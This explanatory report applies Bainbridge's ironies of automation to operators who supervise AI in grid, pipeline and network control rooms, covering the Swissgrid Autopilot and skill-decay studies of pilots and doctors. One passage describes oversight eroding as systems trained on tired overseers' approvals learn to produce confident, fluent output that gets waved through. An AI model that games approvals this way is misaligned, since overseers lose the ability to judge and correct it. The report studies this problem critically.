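# Ironies of automation for operators who supervise AI-run infrastructure

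## What control-room operators do and which tasks AI now performs

The ironies of automation are the problems that arise when a machine takes over the routine part of a job and a person stays on to supervise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge named them in a 1983 paper. She argued that the person is left with the hardest tasks and gets fewer chances to practise for them. Most research since then concerns pilots, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. Companies that run electricity grids, pipelines and computer networks also have control-room operators who supervise automatic systems, and a few of these companies have started to let AI make decisions that their staff used to make. How far Bainbridge's argument applies to these operators depends on what they do and how much of it AI has taken over. So far AI has taken over less than the publicity suggests, though there is one clear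 case in Switzerland.

### A shift at the desk

On an electricity grid, generation and consumption have to match at every moment. If consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. The operator (the person at the control desk, not the firm that owns the wires) starts a shift by taking over from a colleague and reading the day's plan, which covers the lines out for maintenance, the output expected from each power station, and the wind and sun forecasts. After that, the operator mostly watches the grid and makes small corrections. Instruments show the frequency, the voltages, the power on each line and the position of each circuit breaker. The operator can ask a power station for more or less output, switch lines in and out, adjust voltages and, as a last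 resort, cut off customers.

Ordinary events upset the balance. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an account from the Swiss grid company Swissgrid, lists wrong forecasts of weather or consumption, late changes at power stations and unusual flows from abroad. Some failures happen too fast for an operator to respond. Protective relays, local devices that open a breaker when they detect a short circuit, act in a fraction of a second, and the frequency can drop within seconds of the loss of a large power station. An operator may have some minutes to deal with an overloaded line, but a wrong choice can overload the next line as well.

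A pipeline operator monitors pressures, flow rates, temperatures and tank levels along hundreds of kilometres of pipe, and controls pumps or compressors, valves, and the pressure held at each station. Operators spend much of a shift on planned tasks, such as switching from one batch of fuel to the next, filling a tank or starting a delivery. In an oil line, a valve that closes at the wrong moment sends a pressure surge down the pipe within seconds, but a small leak can go unnoticed for hours because the readings normally fluctuate. Gas is compressible, so a gas line stores a reserve in the pipe itself, and a shortfall in supply usually takes hours to reach customers.

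At a telecommunications or cloud company, the control room is called a network operations centre. Its screens show traffic volumes, delays, lost data and the health of routers and links. Operators can reroute traffic, restart equipment, and change or withdraw the configuration that tells each device where to send data. On a quiet shift they work through fault reports and supervise planned changes. These changes are risky because a faulty configuration can reach thousands of devices in seconds.

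### SCADA, energy management systems and alarms

Operators rarely touch the equipment. On grids and pipelines they work through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the computer system that collects remote measurements and sends commands to valves, pumps and breakers. A small computer at each substation or pump station reads the local instruments, and the central system collects its readings, typically every few seconds, and displays them. When the operator selects a breaker and confirms the command, the central system sends it to the station's computer. The next readings show whether the breaker moved. Network operations centres have their own software for monitoring and control.

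In a grid control room, an energy management system runs on top of SCADA and does the calculations. Some readings are always missing or wrong, so a program called a state estimator fits a model of the whole network to the readings that do arrive. A second program, contingency analysis, simulates the loss of each important line or power station in turn and lists the losses that would overload other equipment. A third, automatic generation control, compares frequency and cross-border flows with their targets and sends new settings to power stations every few seconds.

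Utilities have also added systems for local networks and for small generators such as rooftop solar. According to Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), operators must start, set up and interpret studies by hand across all these tools. *Enline* promotes a commercial assistant for grid operators, but Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024) described much the same problem in *Digital Twin + AI*, with too many displays and too many manual processes.

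Alarms add to the operator's workload. An alarm is a message, usually with a sound, that a reading has crossed a limit or a device has changed state. The operator acknowledges it, works out the cause and decides whether to act. One fault can set off dozens of alarms because every affected device reports its own symptom.

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. Automatic generation control has worked this way for decades. The operator sets the schedule, and the program adjusts the power stations' output without anyone approving each command. This is called closed-loop control, and control rooms used it long before they used AI.

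### Advice, action and learned controllers

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that a machine can take over four stages of a task separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. When a power line is close to overload, SCADA gathers the readings and contingency analysis works out what the overload threatens. Software that ranks possible switching actions takes over part of the decision, and software that opens the breaker also takes over the action. An advisory tool, such as GridOptions at the grid company TenneT, proposes actions but leaves the decision and its execution to the operator.

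NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, named three modes for AI in a November 2024 white paper: active control, co-pilot and decision support. Active control appears to mean closed-loop control, while the other two modes appear to require a person to carry out or approve any action on grid equipment.

AI differs from earlier automation in how the software gets its behaviour. In a rule-based controller, an engineer writes the rules, such as raising output by a set amount when the frequency falls below a set value. Anyone who has the rules can work out beforehand what the controller will do. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the company that manages most of the Texas grid, describes both methods. In supervised learning, a program uses examples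 with known answers to learn how inputs relate to outputs, for instance how temperature and time of day relate to electricity demand. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives rewards or penalties.

The result is often a large set of numerical weights that nobody wrote and nobody can read as rules. Decision trees also come from data, but ERCOT describes them as easy to follow. According to the same white paper, experts who rely on their own experience may hesitate to trust a more complex model's recommendation if they cannot trace it, especially where reliability is crucial.

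Engineers therefore have to learn by testing what they could have read in a written rule, and tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that AI may make erratic decisions in natural disasters or other emergencies that are barely represented in its training data. Written rules also fail in unforeseen conditions, but engineers can often tell by reading a rule where it will stop making sense. Agents built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) are even harder to predict. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that these agents, unlike traditional automation, can combine actions in new sequences and change tactics as they run.

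### The Swissgrid Optimizer Autopilot

Swissgrid's system began as an advisory tool and now acts by itself. Nearly all public information about it comes from the company, which has an interest in presenting it as a success.

Its task is to activate control energy, the reserve power that corrects imbalances between generation and consumption. Swissgrid buys this in several forms. Automatic reserve, which responds to a control signal, costs the most on average, followed by manual reserve and then replacement reserve. An operator who orders enough of the cheaper reserves early will need less automatic reserve, but must first estimate the size of the coming imbalance. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the project's web page, says that operators had hardly any time for this analysis on a busy day and that the real-time complexity exceeds human capacity.

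The idea came out of several master's theses. According to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a slide deck for the firms that trade on the Swiss grid, the company started a proof of concept in November 2023 and put an advisory version into the control room in May 2024. Operators had activated control energy for decades and were sceptical that a machine should suddenly do it better. The tool was meant to relieve them when they were short of time, but they hardly used it, partly because using it took time. Steiner recounts that Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate.

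Swissgrid responded by removing the step in which a person carried out the tool's advice. Between January and May 2025 it turned the tool into an autopilot and brought it into what Steiner calls productive operation, although the same account also refers to a "pilot application". A machine-learning model, which needs two years of past data to train, forecasts the imbalance. An optimisation program then picks the cheapest combination of reserves, and the system activates them. The program chooses reserves using prices and a stated goal, so only the forecast is learned and the Autopilot combines a learned and a conventional controller. All four stages of the task now run without a person, while operators keep an overview and regularly check and categorise the results.

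By November 2025 the Autopilot performed 96% of activations, according to Swissgrid. The company set its results beside those of the operators:

| Swissgrid's measure | Operators | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the imbalance forecast | 81 MW | 51 MW |
| Projected annual cost | €256 million | €198 million |

The Autopilot achieved the saving by activating about a quarter more of the cheaper reserves and 28% less automatic reserve. It also had to follow an activation in one direction with one in the opposite direction somewhat more often. Swissgrid describes this approach as riskier but says better forecasts make the risk acceptable.

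Other figures also suggest a benefit but don't establish its size. In a January statement on the control energy market, Swissgrid (2026) reported 22% fewer activations of automatic reserve in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier, and credited the Autopilot with part of the fall. Better solar forecasts from market participants also reduced the need for control energy in that period. In April, Swissgrid (2026) reported that its procurement costs fell from CHF 684.5 million to CHF 462.6 million in 2025, and named both the Autopilot and better purchasing as causes. Swissgrid's annual report puts the savings at tens of millions of francs, and Swissinfo, a news service, puts them at €20 million. None of these figures was measured independently, but they can all be true, since the Autopilot ran for only part of 2025 and the €58 million gap in the table is a projection for a full year.

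The market soon changed in a way the learned part had not been trained for. On 1 January 2026 Switzerland introduced a price rule that rewards trading firms for deliberately deviating from their schedules when this helps to balance the country. If the Autopilot orders reserve against a forecast shortage and the firms react to the same shortage, the two corrections add up and overshoot. Two months before the change, Swissgrid told the firms that the existing model could not anticipate their reaction. A model trained on recent data would do better when firms react this way and worse the rest of the time, so the company proposed to combine the two models, and planned new dashboards and joint training for its operators. A rule-based controller can also go out of date when a market changes, but engineers must wait for new data before they can retrain a learned one. Until then, its operating envelope,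 the range of conditions in which people can rely on it, is smaller by an amount that is hard to state.

In thousands of simulations of a power grid, RAND found that overall performance began to decline as more of the simulated operators gained AI, because those without it struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected actions.

It is also unclear how much operators can catch in their checks. Swissgrid automated the task on the grounds that people lacked the time and capacity to do the analysis, and the same people now review the outcome.

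### What else is in service in late 2026

Few closed-loop uses outside Switzerland have been confirmed. The best known is in data-centre cooling. In 2018, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind announced that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres, under staff supervision. An earlier version had only made recommendations, so the system moved from advising to acting, as Swissgrid's did. In both cases, the information comes from the company itself.

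*Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that DEWA, Dubai's state utility, claims to have launched an AI controller in 2025 that allows autonomous control of a gas turbine. The claim concerns one machine in a power station and comes without operating results. DEWA also planned to switch on a "virtual engineer" in June 2026, an advisory tool that would predict failures and recommend improvements. RAND describes AI systems that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, but these act at the customer's end rather than in a control room. A confirmed case of a learned controller running in closed loop is harder to find for oil and gas pipelines.

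Most AI in grid companies works on the first two stages, gathering and analysing information. In late 2022 and early 2023, the electricity engineers' association CIGRE surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, more than half of them grid companies. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* used the survey and a review of industry cases to select five uses that were mature enough, and of enough interest, to study: forecasts of renewable output, assessment of grid security, alarm management, visual inspection of equipment, and relief of overloaded lines. In August 2025 ERCOT listed only two current uses. One forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other flags abnormal market prices. *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), from the grid-company network ISON, treated AI as decision support still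 at the stage of research scoping.

The language-model projects of 2026 are pilots or plans. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a project at the French grid company RTE that connected a language model to the company's grid simulator. In preliminary tests, the model completed a multi-step contingency analysis on real-size French grids. Picault and Goubet want humans to explicitly validate critical actions, and they see several obstacles to operational use. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for grid operations. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a partnership in which a national laboratory and Amazon will test operator-support tools in the laboratory's control centre.

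Security rules slow AI's move from the laboratory to the control room. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) reports that NERC's rules for critical infrastructure currently allow no cloud service, so the designers want a model that runs on the utility's premises, on a laptop if necessary.

In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) found in October that AI was helping utilities forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that inconsistent outputs and outputs that nobody can audit were limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct "what an AI system read, what it did and why".

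## Bainbridge's argument and what follows from it

Swissgrid's operators now check a program that forecasts imbalances better than they do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described operators in much the same position, with examples from process plants and aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what people might expect. Engineers hoped that automation would remove the problems of relying on a human operator, but she thought it could make them bigger. Her five-page paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. A reader can accept some steps of her argument and doubt others.

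### The premises

Bainbridge does not number her premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks that they can specify.
2. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the automatic system.
3. To take over, an operator needs manual skill, knowledge of the process and a current picture of what the plant is doing.
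4. People acquire and keep all three by controlling the process regularly.
5. Once the automation works well, the operator rarely controls the process.

An operator who has to take over is therefore less prepared than someone who has been controlling the plant all along. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload, and is likely to have neither.

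Manual skill here means knowing how far to move a control, and when. Bainbridge cites studies that compared experienced and inexperienced plant operators as they changed a process's output level. The experienced operators made few adjustments, and the output moved smoothly to the new level, while with inexperienced operators the output swung back and forth around the target. She argued that this skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. Such an operator waits for the result of each adjustment and then can't tell whether a bad reading comes from the fault or from the adjustment, and each correction adds to the work.

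An operator who knows the process can invent a response when no procedure fits. People recall such knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they build it by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience without practical exercises.

Operators need time to form a picture of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. They remembered the results of predictions and decisions they expected to need, as well as readings. A grid operator who has spent the morning rerouting power around a line under maintenance knows which neighbouring line has little capacity left, while one who watched a program do the same work may have to look it up with only minutes to spare.

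The argument depends most on the claim that operators must control the plant regularly to keep these abilities. Bainbridge gives little direct evidence for this claim, so the argument's strength depends on experiments that measure how fast skills fade. She also allows that operators who are interrupted by alarms all day get plenty of practice, and that a simulator can supply some of the practice that a quiet plant does not.

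With a learned controller, the operator also has to handle any conditions that were rare in the training data, and nobody has listed those conditions.

### Checking a faster computer

Bainbridge pointed out that if operators only watch the system and call a supervisor when it misbehaves, the supervisor will be out of practice too. People also can't watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour, so an alarm system has to monitor the process, and then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The job is also boring but carries great responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

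Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in asking operators to check a computer's decisions, which she called "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster, consider more variables and apply the criteria more precisely than an operator can. The operator therefore can't confirm in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for accepting one and rejecting another.

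Swissgrid's operators face this difficulty. The Autopilot's forecasts are better than theirs on average, so an operator who disagrees with a forecast has weak grounds for overruling it.

Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong for some kinds of checking, because testing an answer can be much easier than finding one. An operator who would never have thought of a particular switching plan can run it through contingency analysis and see whether it clears the overload without causing another. That takes a separate program and some time, so it suits an advisory tool better than a controller that acts every few seconds. Operators can also set limits on what a controller may do and review the results afterwards. These checks can show that a decision was safe enough, though not that it was the best one.

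Bainbridge wrote that if operators must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a speed that they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly suggests reducing the speed or scope of today's systems' autonomous decisions until supervisors can keep up. A company that did this would give up some of the benefit of automating.

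Tools that only advise operators have a similar weakness. Operators who follow advice get no practice in thinking problems through, and Bainbridge expected them to react more slowly than if they worked out the actions themselves. She also cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload. This kind of extra work may help explain why Swissgrid's operators neglected their advisory tool.

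### When to shut down, automate or practise

Bainbridge's advice depends mainly on how quickly failures develop and how much it costs to stop the process. She did not conclude that companies should simply automate less.

| Situation | Bainbridge's advice |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can run on for several minutes while someone investigates | An operator can shut it down by hand |
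| Failures develop within seconds and without warning | Respond automatically, whatever the cost; if this is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, do not build the process |
| Failures are slower than that but still urgent | Operators buy time with heavily practised responses, learned on a realistic simulator; machines carry out any actions that do not fit into the time |

Protective relays already follow Bainbridge's rule for failures that take seconds. A network company may be able to withdraw a faulty configuration automatically with little disruption, and a pipeline company can often stop its pumps while operators investigate an odd reading, as long as stopping them does not cause a pressure surge. A grid company cannot shut down without cutting off customers, which is the harm it is trying to prevent. It depends on practised operators for any failure too slow or too complicated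 for a relay.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impossible. Simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so she wanted training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. She thought it made little sense to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Because the most successful automation rarely needs anyone to step in, it may need the most spending on training.

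Her other remedies concern the design of the automatic system. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) describes an example from his work as a US accident investigator. One engine of a Boeing 747 lost power on a flight from Taipei to San Francisco. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control shortly before it would have hit the sea. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements of this kind and to fail obviously, not gradually.

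### Worse takeovers and total harm

Automation may reduce overall harm even if operators handle each takeover worse, because takeovers become rarer. Bainbridge argued that takeovers get harder, but her only conclusion about overall harm was that automation does not necessarily remove the difficulties.

An invented example shows how much worse operators would have to perform in takeovers to cancel the benefit of automation. Suppose a control room has 100 upsets a year and operators in manual control mishandle 1% of them, which produces one bad outcome a year. If automation handles 95 of the upsets, operators would have to mishandle 20% of the remaining five to produce the same total. If automation handles 99, the total can't exceed one a year even if operators always mishandle the remaining upset.

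The break-even failure rate is the manual failure rate divided by the share of upsets that automation leaves over:

| Upsets absorbed | Takeovers a year | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10% |
| 95% | 5 | 20% |
| 98% | 2 | 50% |
| 99% | 1 | 100% |

The calculation strongly favors automation partly because it treats all bad outcomes as equally severe. If a mishandled takeover does five times as much damage as a mishandled upset did under manual control, the threshold at 95% falls from 20% to 4%. The calculation also ignores failures that automation creates. If the automatic system itself causes three extra upsets a year, operators face eight takeovers instead of five, and the threshold falls from 20% to 12.5%. Nor does the calculation count damage from automation faults that nobody notices, since these involve no takeover.

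A less obvious problem follows from the premise that designers automate what they can specify. Suppose they automated the 95 easy upsets, and the one bad outcome a year had always come from the five hard ones. Operators under manual control were then already mishandling one in five of the hard upsets. Automation would prevent none of these bad outcomes, and any loss of operator skill would increase the total. The comfortable margin in the table exists only to the extent that automation handles upsets that people would have mishandled.

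The failure rate also depends on how many upsets the automation handles. In a control room with 20 operators, 100 upsets a year give each operator about five. If operators have to take over only five times a year in total, each does so about once every four years. With one takeover a year, each does so about once every 20 years. The operators lose practice, and the company has hardly any cases from which to estimate how they would perform. But steadier automatic control may prevent some upsets from starting, and the calculation leaves that out too.

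Strauch wrote that two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States when Bainbridge's paper appeared. By 2017, the country had gone four years without a fatal airline jet accident. Accidents had also become less frequent at refineries and nuclear power stations. Strauch credited better hardware and software, procedures, oversight and training, so automation doesn't explain all of the improvement, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. Still, these figures make it hard to argue that automation raised the total harm in those industries.

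Strauch nevertheless considered the ironies unresolved. Designers can't promise a system without unexpected faults, so companies keep operators, who still face the same problem. One of his cases closely matches Bainbridge's prediction of unsteady control. The captains of a cruise ship entered the wrong sea conditions into its navigation system, raised a steering limit to silence the alarms, and left the second mate in charge. When the ship began to turn too sharply, the mate took manual control and made the swings worse. The ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. The mate didn't know about the settings, so the accident is better evidence that operators lack a picture of the system's state when they take over than that their manual skills fade.

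Strauch also found that automation can hide a weak operator. The captain in a 1994 crash near Columbus, Ohio, had failed two qualifying flights, passing each on his second attempt, and he usually let the autopilot fly the approach. On the day of the crash, in cloud and snow, he let the airspeed fall too low. A utility likewise learns little from smooth results under automation about which operators could take over. Bainbridge recommended regular manual control, but the airline in a 2013 crash at San Francisco discouraged even occasional manual flying.

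Strauch picked his accidents because they fitted the argument, so they can't show how common such failures are. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, found the ironies still present after technology had become faster and more reliable. They also reported new ones in cloud computing, where cheap computing power lets developers bypass company procedures. But they worked from published and reported cases, and acknowledged that they, too, could not determine how widespread the problems were.

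### Could full automation remove the problem?

Bainbridge doubted that a company could solve the problem of takeovers by automating everything. She argued that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of operating problems. She admitted that her evidence for this was thin, because people who had collected the figures found them hard to interpret and were reluctant to publish them. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator also still leaves behind the tasks that are too hard to automate. Some modes of operation are not worth the cost of automating, and the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with no person in it.

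Designers also make errors, so full automation moves human error from operation to design, but this doesn't mean that as much error remains. A designer has months to find mistakes, with help from colleagues and tests, while an operator may have two minutes to act. But a design error is present in every copy of the system and can go unnoticed until certain conditions trigger it.

Full automation works for some narrow tasks, such as those protective relays perform, but is much harder for a whole grid. Bainbridge quotes a 1975 paper by Bibby and colleagues, who named electric power networks as an example of highly automated systems that still need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them.

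A newer version of the objection is that AI will become so reliable at doing what people want that oversight becomes unnecessary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, while current rules already require oversight. They also describe how oversight could get worse over time. Tired overseers approve confident, fluent output without much thought, and developers who train a system on those approvals teach it to produce more of the same. This could happen with language-model assistants in a control room, but not with a controller that learns only from physical measurements or market data, since operators' approvals play no part in its training. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite also comes from office tasks such as writing and programming, so it supports their case less directly in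 a control room.

### Operators' adjustments as a source of safety

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, find irony in human factors itself, the field that studies how people work with machines. They argue that the field treats people as unreliable machine parts and uses training, procedures, design and automation to make their behaviour more uniform. In their view, systems need people who vary what they do, because real conditions never quite match what the designers imagined. They cite a study of anaesthetists who received new patient-monitoring equipment. The staff worked out their own elaborate set-up routine, which they had to go through before each operation to get a screen on which they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

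Hollnagel and Dekker say that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. This criticism is fair for the numbered premises, in which the machine takes some tasks and the operator keeps the others. The anaesthetists' equipment, by contrast, gave them a task that had not existed before. But Bainbridge came close to the point when she wrote that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. She also criticised giving each task to whichever of human or machine does it better, because this ignores how the two work together.

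The criticism also affects the break-even sum, which starts with 100 upsets and depends on who handles them. Operators may prevent many others through small adjustments that nobody records. If automation ends those adjustments, there may be more than 100 upsets to handle. Hollnagel and Dekker give cases, not measurements, so the size of this effect is unknown. Improvising can also do harm, as it did on the cruise ship. A utility could estimate the effect by recording its operators' small adjustments before it automates the task.

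## How skills decay when automation does the work

Since Bainbridge's paper, researchers have tested whether airline pilots, people running simulated plants and doctors who use AI lose their skills once a machine does the routine work. Pilots who rarely fly by hand seem to do it less accurately. They have more serious trouble keeping track of the flight and working out what has gone wrong, and these abilities are closer to what a control-room operator needs.

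### What counts as decay

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Two other problems can look the same to an observer. An operator who joined after the automation arrived may never have learned the skill. Another may still have it but take less care while the automation is there to help, and would do as well as ever if it were removed. A refresher course may restore a decayed skill, but it won't be enough for someone who never learned the job, and an operator who has become careless may need a different tool instead of more training.

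Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the basic skills. But in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results when they later worked independently than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors in total.

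To show decay, a researcher would test people's unaided performance before the automation arrives and again later, and compare them with similar people who kept working by hand. None of the studies of working professionals described below did all of this.

Results also depend on whether a study tested manual control or cognitive skill, meaning diagnosis, planning and keeping track of the process. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped all their flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills surprisingly well if they had first learned them well, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites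 a similar finding by Arthur and colleagues (1998) that unused skills fade faster in cognitive tasks, and in tasks that demand accuracy, than in physical ones.

Unlike people who are idle for four months, pilots who supervise an autopilot can follow what it does and check its calculations, which might preserve their cognitive skills.

### Pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested this idea on 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had nearly 18,000 flying hours each on average, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft from point to point. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows a pilot which way to steer.)

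The pilots still flew reasonably well by hand. While arriving at the airport with both aids off, they strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes and more than 10 knots from 7 of 48 assigned speeds. With the autopilot on, they strayed that far from 1 altitude and 4 speeds, and the differences were not statistically significant. The exception was the missed approach, the busy climb after a pilot gives up on landing, where they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

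The pilots did much worse when navigating without the computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the older radio equipment, although none of them practised with it, but they lost track of their position. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

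The researchers also disabled the warnings for faulty instruments without telling the pilots, then introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not identify the fault. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they had left their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of them flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the group set it off at least four times.

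About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the computer's work in everyday flying and lost their skills as a result. Alternatively, they may have been less attentive in the simulator that day.

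Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group with less automation. Some of the 16 pilots may never have been good at diagnosing an instrument fault without a warning. The contrast between manual and cognitive skill also depends on how hard each task was. A missed altitude counted as an error only beyond 300 feet, so a pilot's handling could get noticeably rougher without counting as an error.

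In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) used a finer measure, deviation from the ideal approach path. They tested 126 pilots whom a European airline had picked at random, which avoided a sample skewed toward confident volunteers. Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud after the autopilot and flight director had failed. Short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days, and long-haul pilots between two and four. The short-haul pilots flew more accurately, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school.

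Age doesn't easily explain this, because the short-haul captains, who had more practice, were older on average (43) than the long-haul first officers (36). Aircraft type might explain some of it, because every short-haul pilot flew an Airbus A320 and every long-haul pilot flew the much heavier A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, argue that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but they accept that the study can't fully separate practice from aircraft. Both groups used automation in their daily work but differed in how often they landed, so the result is better evidence that practice matters than that automation does harm.

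The same 2018 paper suggests that some of the difference may be a choice. On the vertical path, 78% of short-haul pilots but only 57% of long-haul pilots kept correcting small errors, while others let them stand, which takes less effort. Among Bainbridge's plant operators, by contrast, the experienced ones made fewer adjustments, so good manual control evidently differs from one process to another.

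*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), indicates how serious the loss can be. On a hand-flown approach, 7 of 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits of a licence test, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. The researchers had deliberately chosen two extreme groups. The captains were about 20 years older, and their latest simulator sessions had concentrated on decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying. The pilots appear to overlap with those in the 2016 study, so this is not an independent confirmation.

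Pilots may not know that their skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots rated their instrument flying skills highly and then flew all five test manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. Operators at a utility could also overrate their skills if asked whether they feel ready to take over from the automation.

### Forgetting how to start up a plant

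Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank ran experiments that more closely resemble control-room work. In *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), they taught people to start up a simulated waste-water plant, which requires a set sequence of steps, and tested them again after a gap. Those who had no refresher in between generally did worse than those who had one.

Because the researchers controlled who practised, they could attribute the difference to practice more confidently than anyone comparing two groups of pilots could. But the participants had learned the task in a short course and were tested weeks later. An operator with 20 years of experience may forget much more slowly. The start-up sequence tested whether people remembered a procedure, not whether they could diagnose a fault that no procedure covers. And no automatic system ran the plant while the participants were away, so the experiment can't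 show whether watching one would have helped them remember.

### Doctors who got used to AI

The study people now cite most directly on AI and lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used AI on some dates and not others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after it.

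The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

These doctors seem unlikely to have lost a skill through lack of use in three months, especially since they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when making decisions without AI. They also mention an experiment on breast-cancer screening in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. If this explanation is right, the doctors changed how they worked, and "deskilling" is a misleading name for that change.

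Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many of the examinations under study. The records do not include how long the doctors spent looking, which might have revealed whether they were hurrying. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the earlier and later patients.

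The fall was also uneven across doctors and centres. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. The centres with the highest initial rates fell the most, which would happen if those initial rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

The examinations with AI may be the best reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, still below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. That difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. Budzyń and colleagues instead think trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided doctors whose performance had already dropped.

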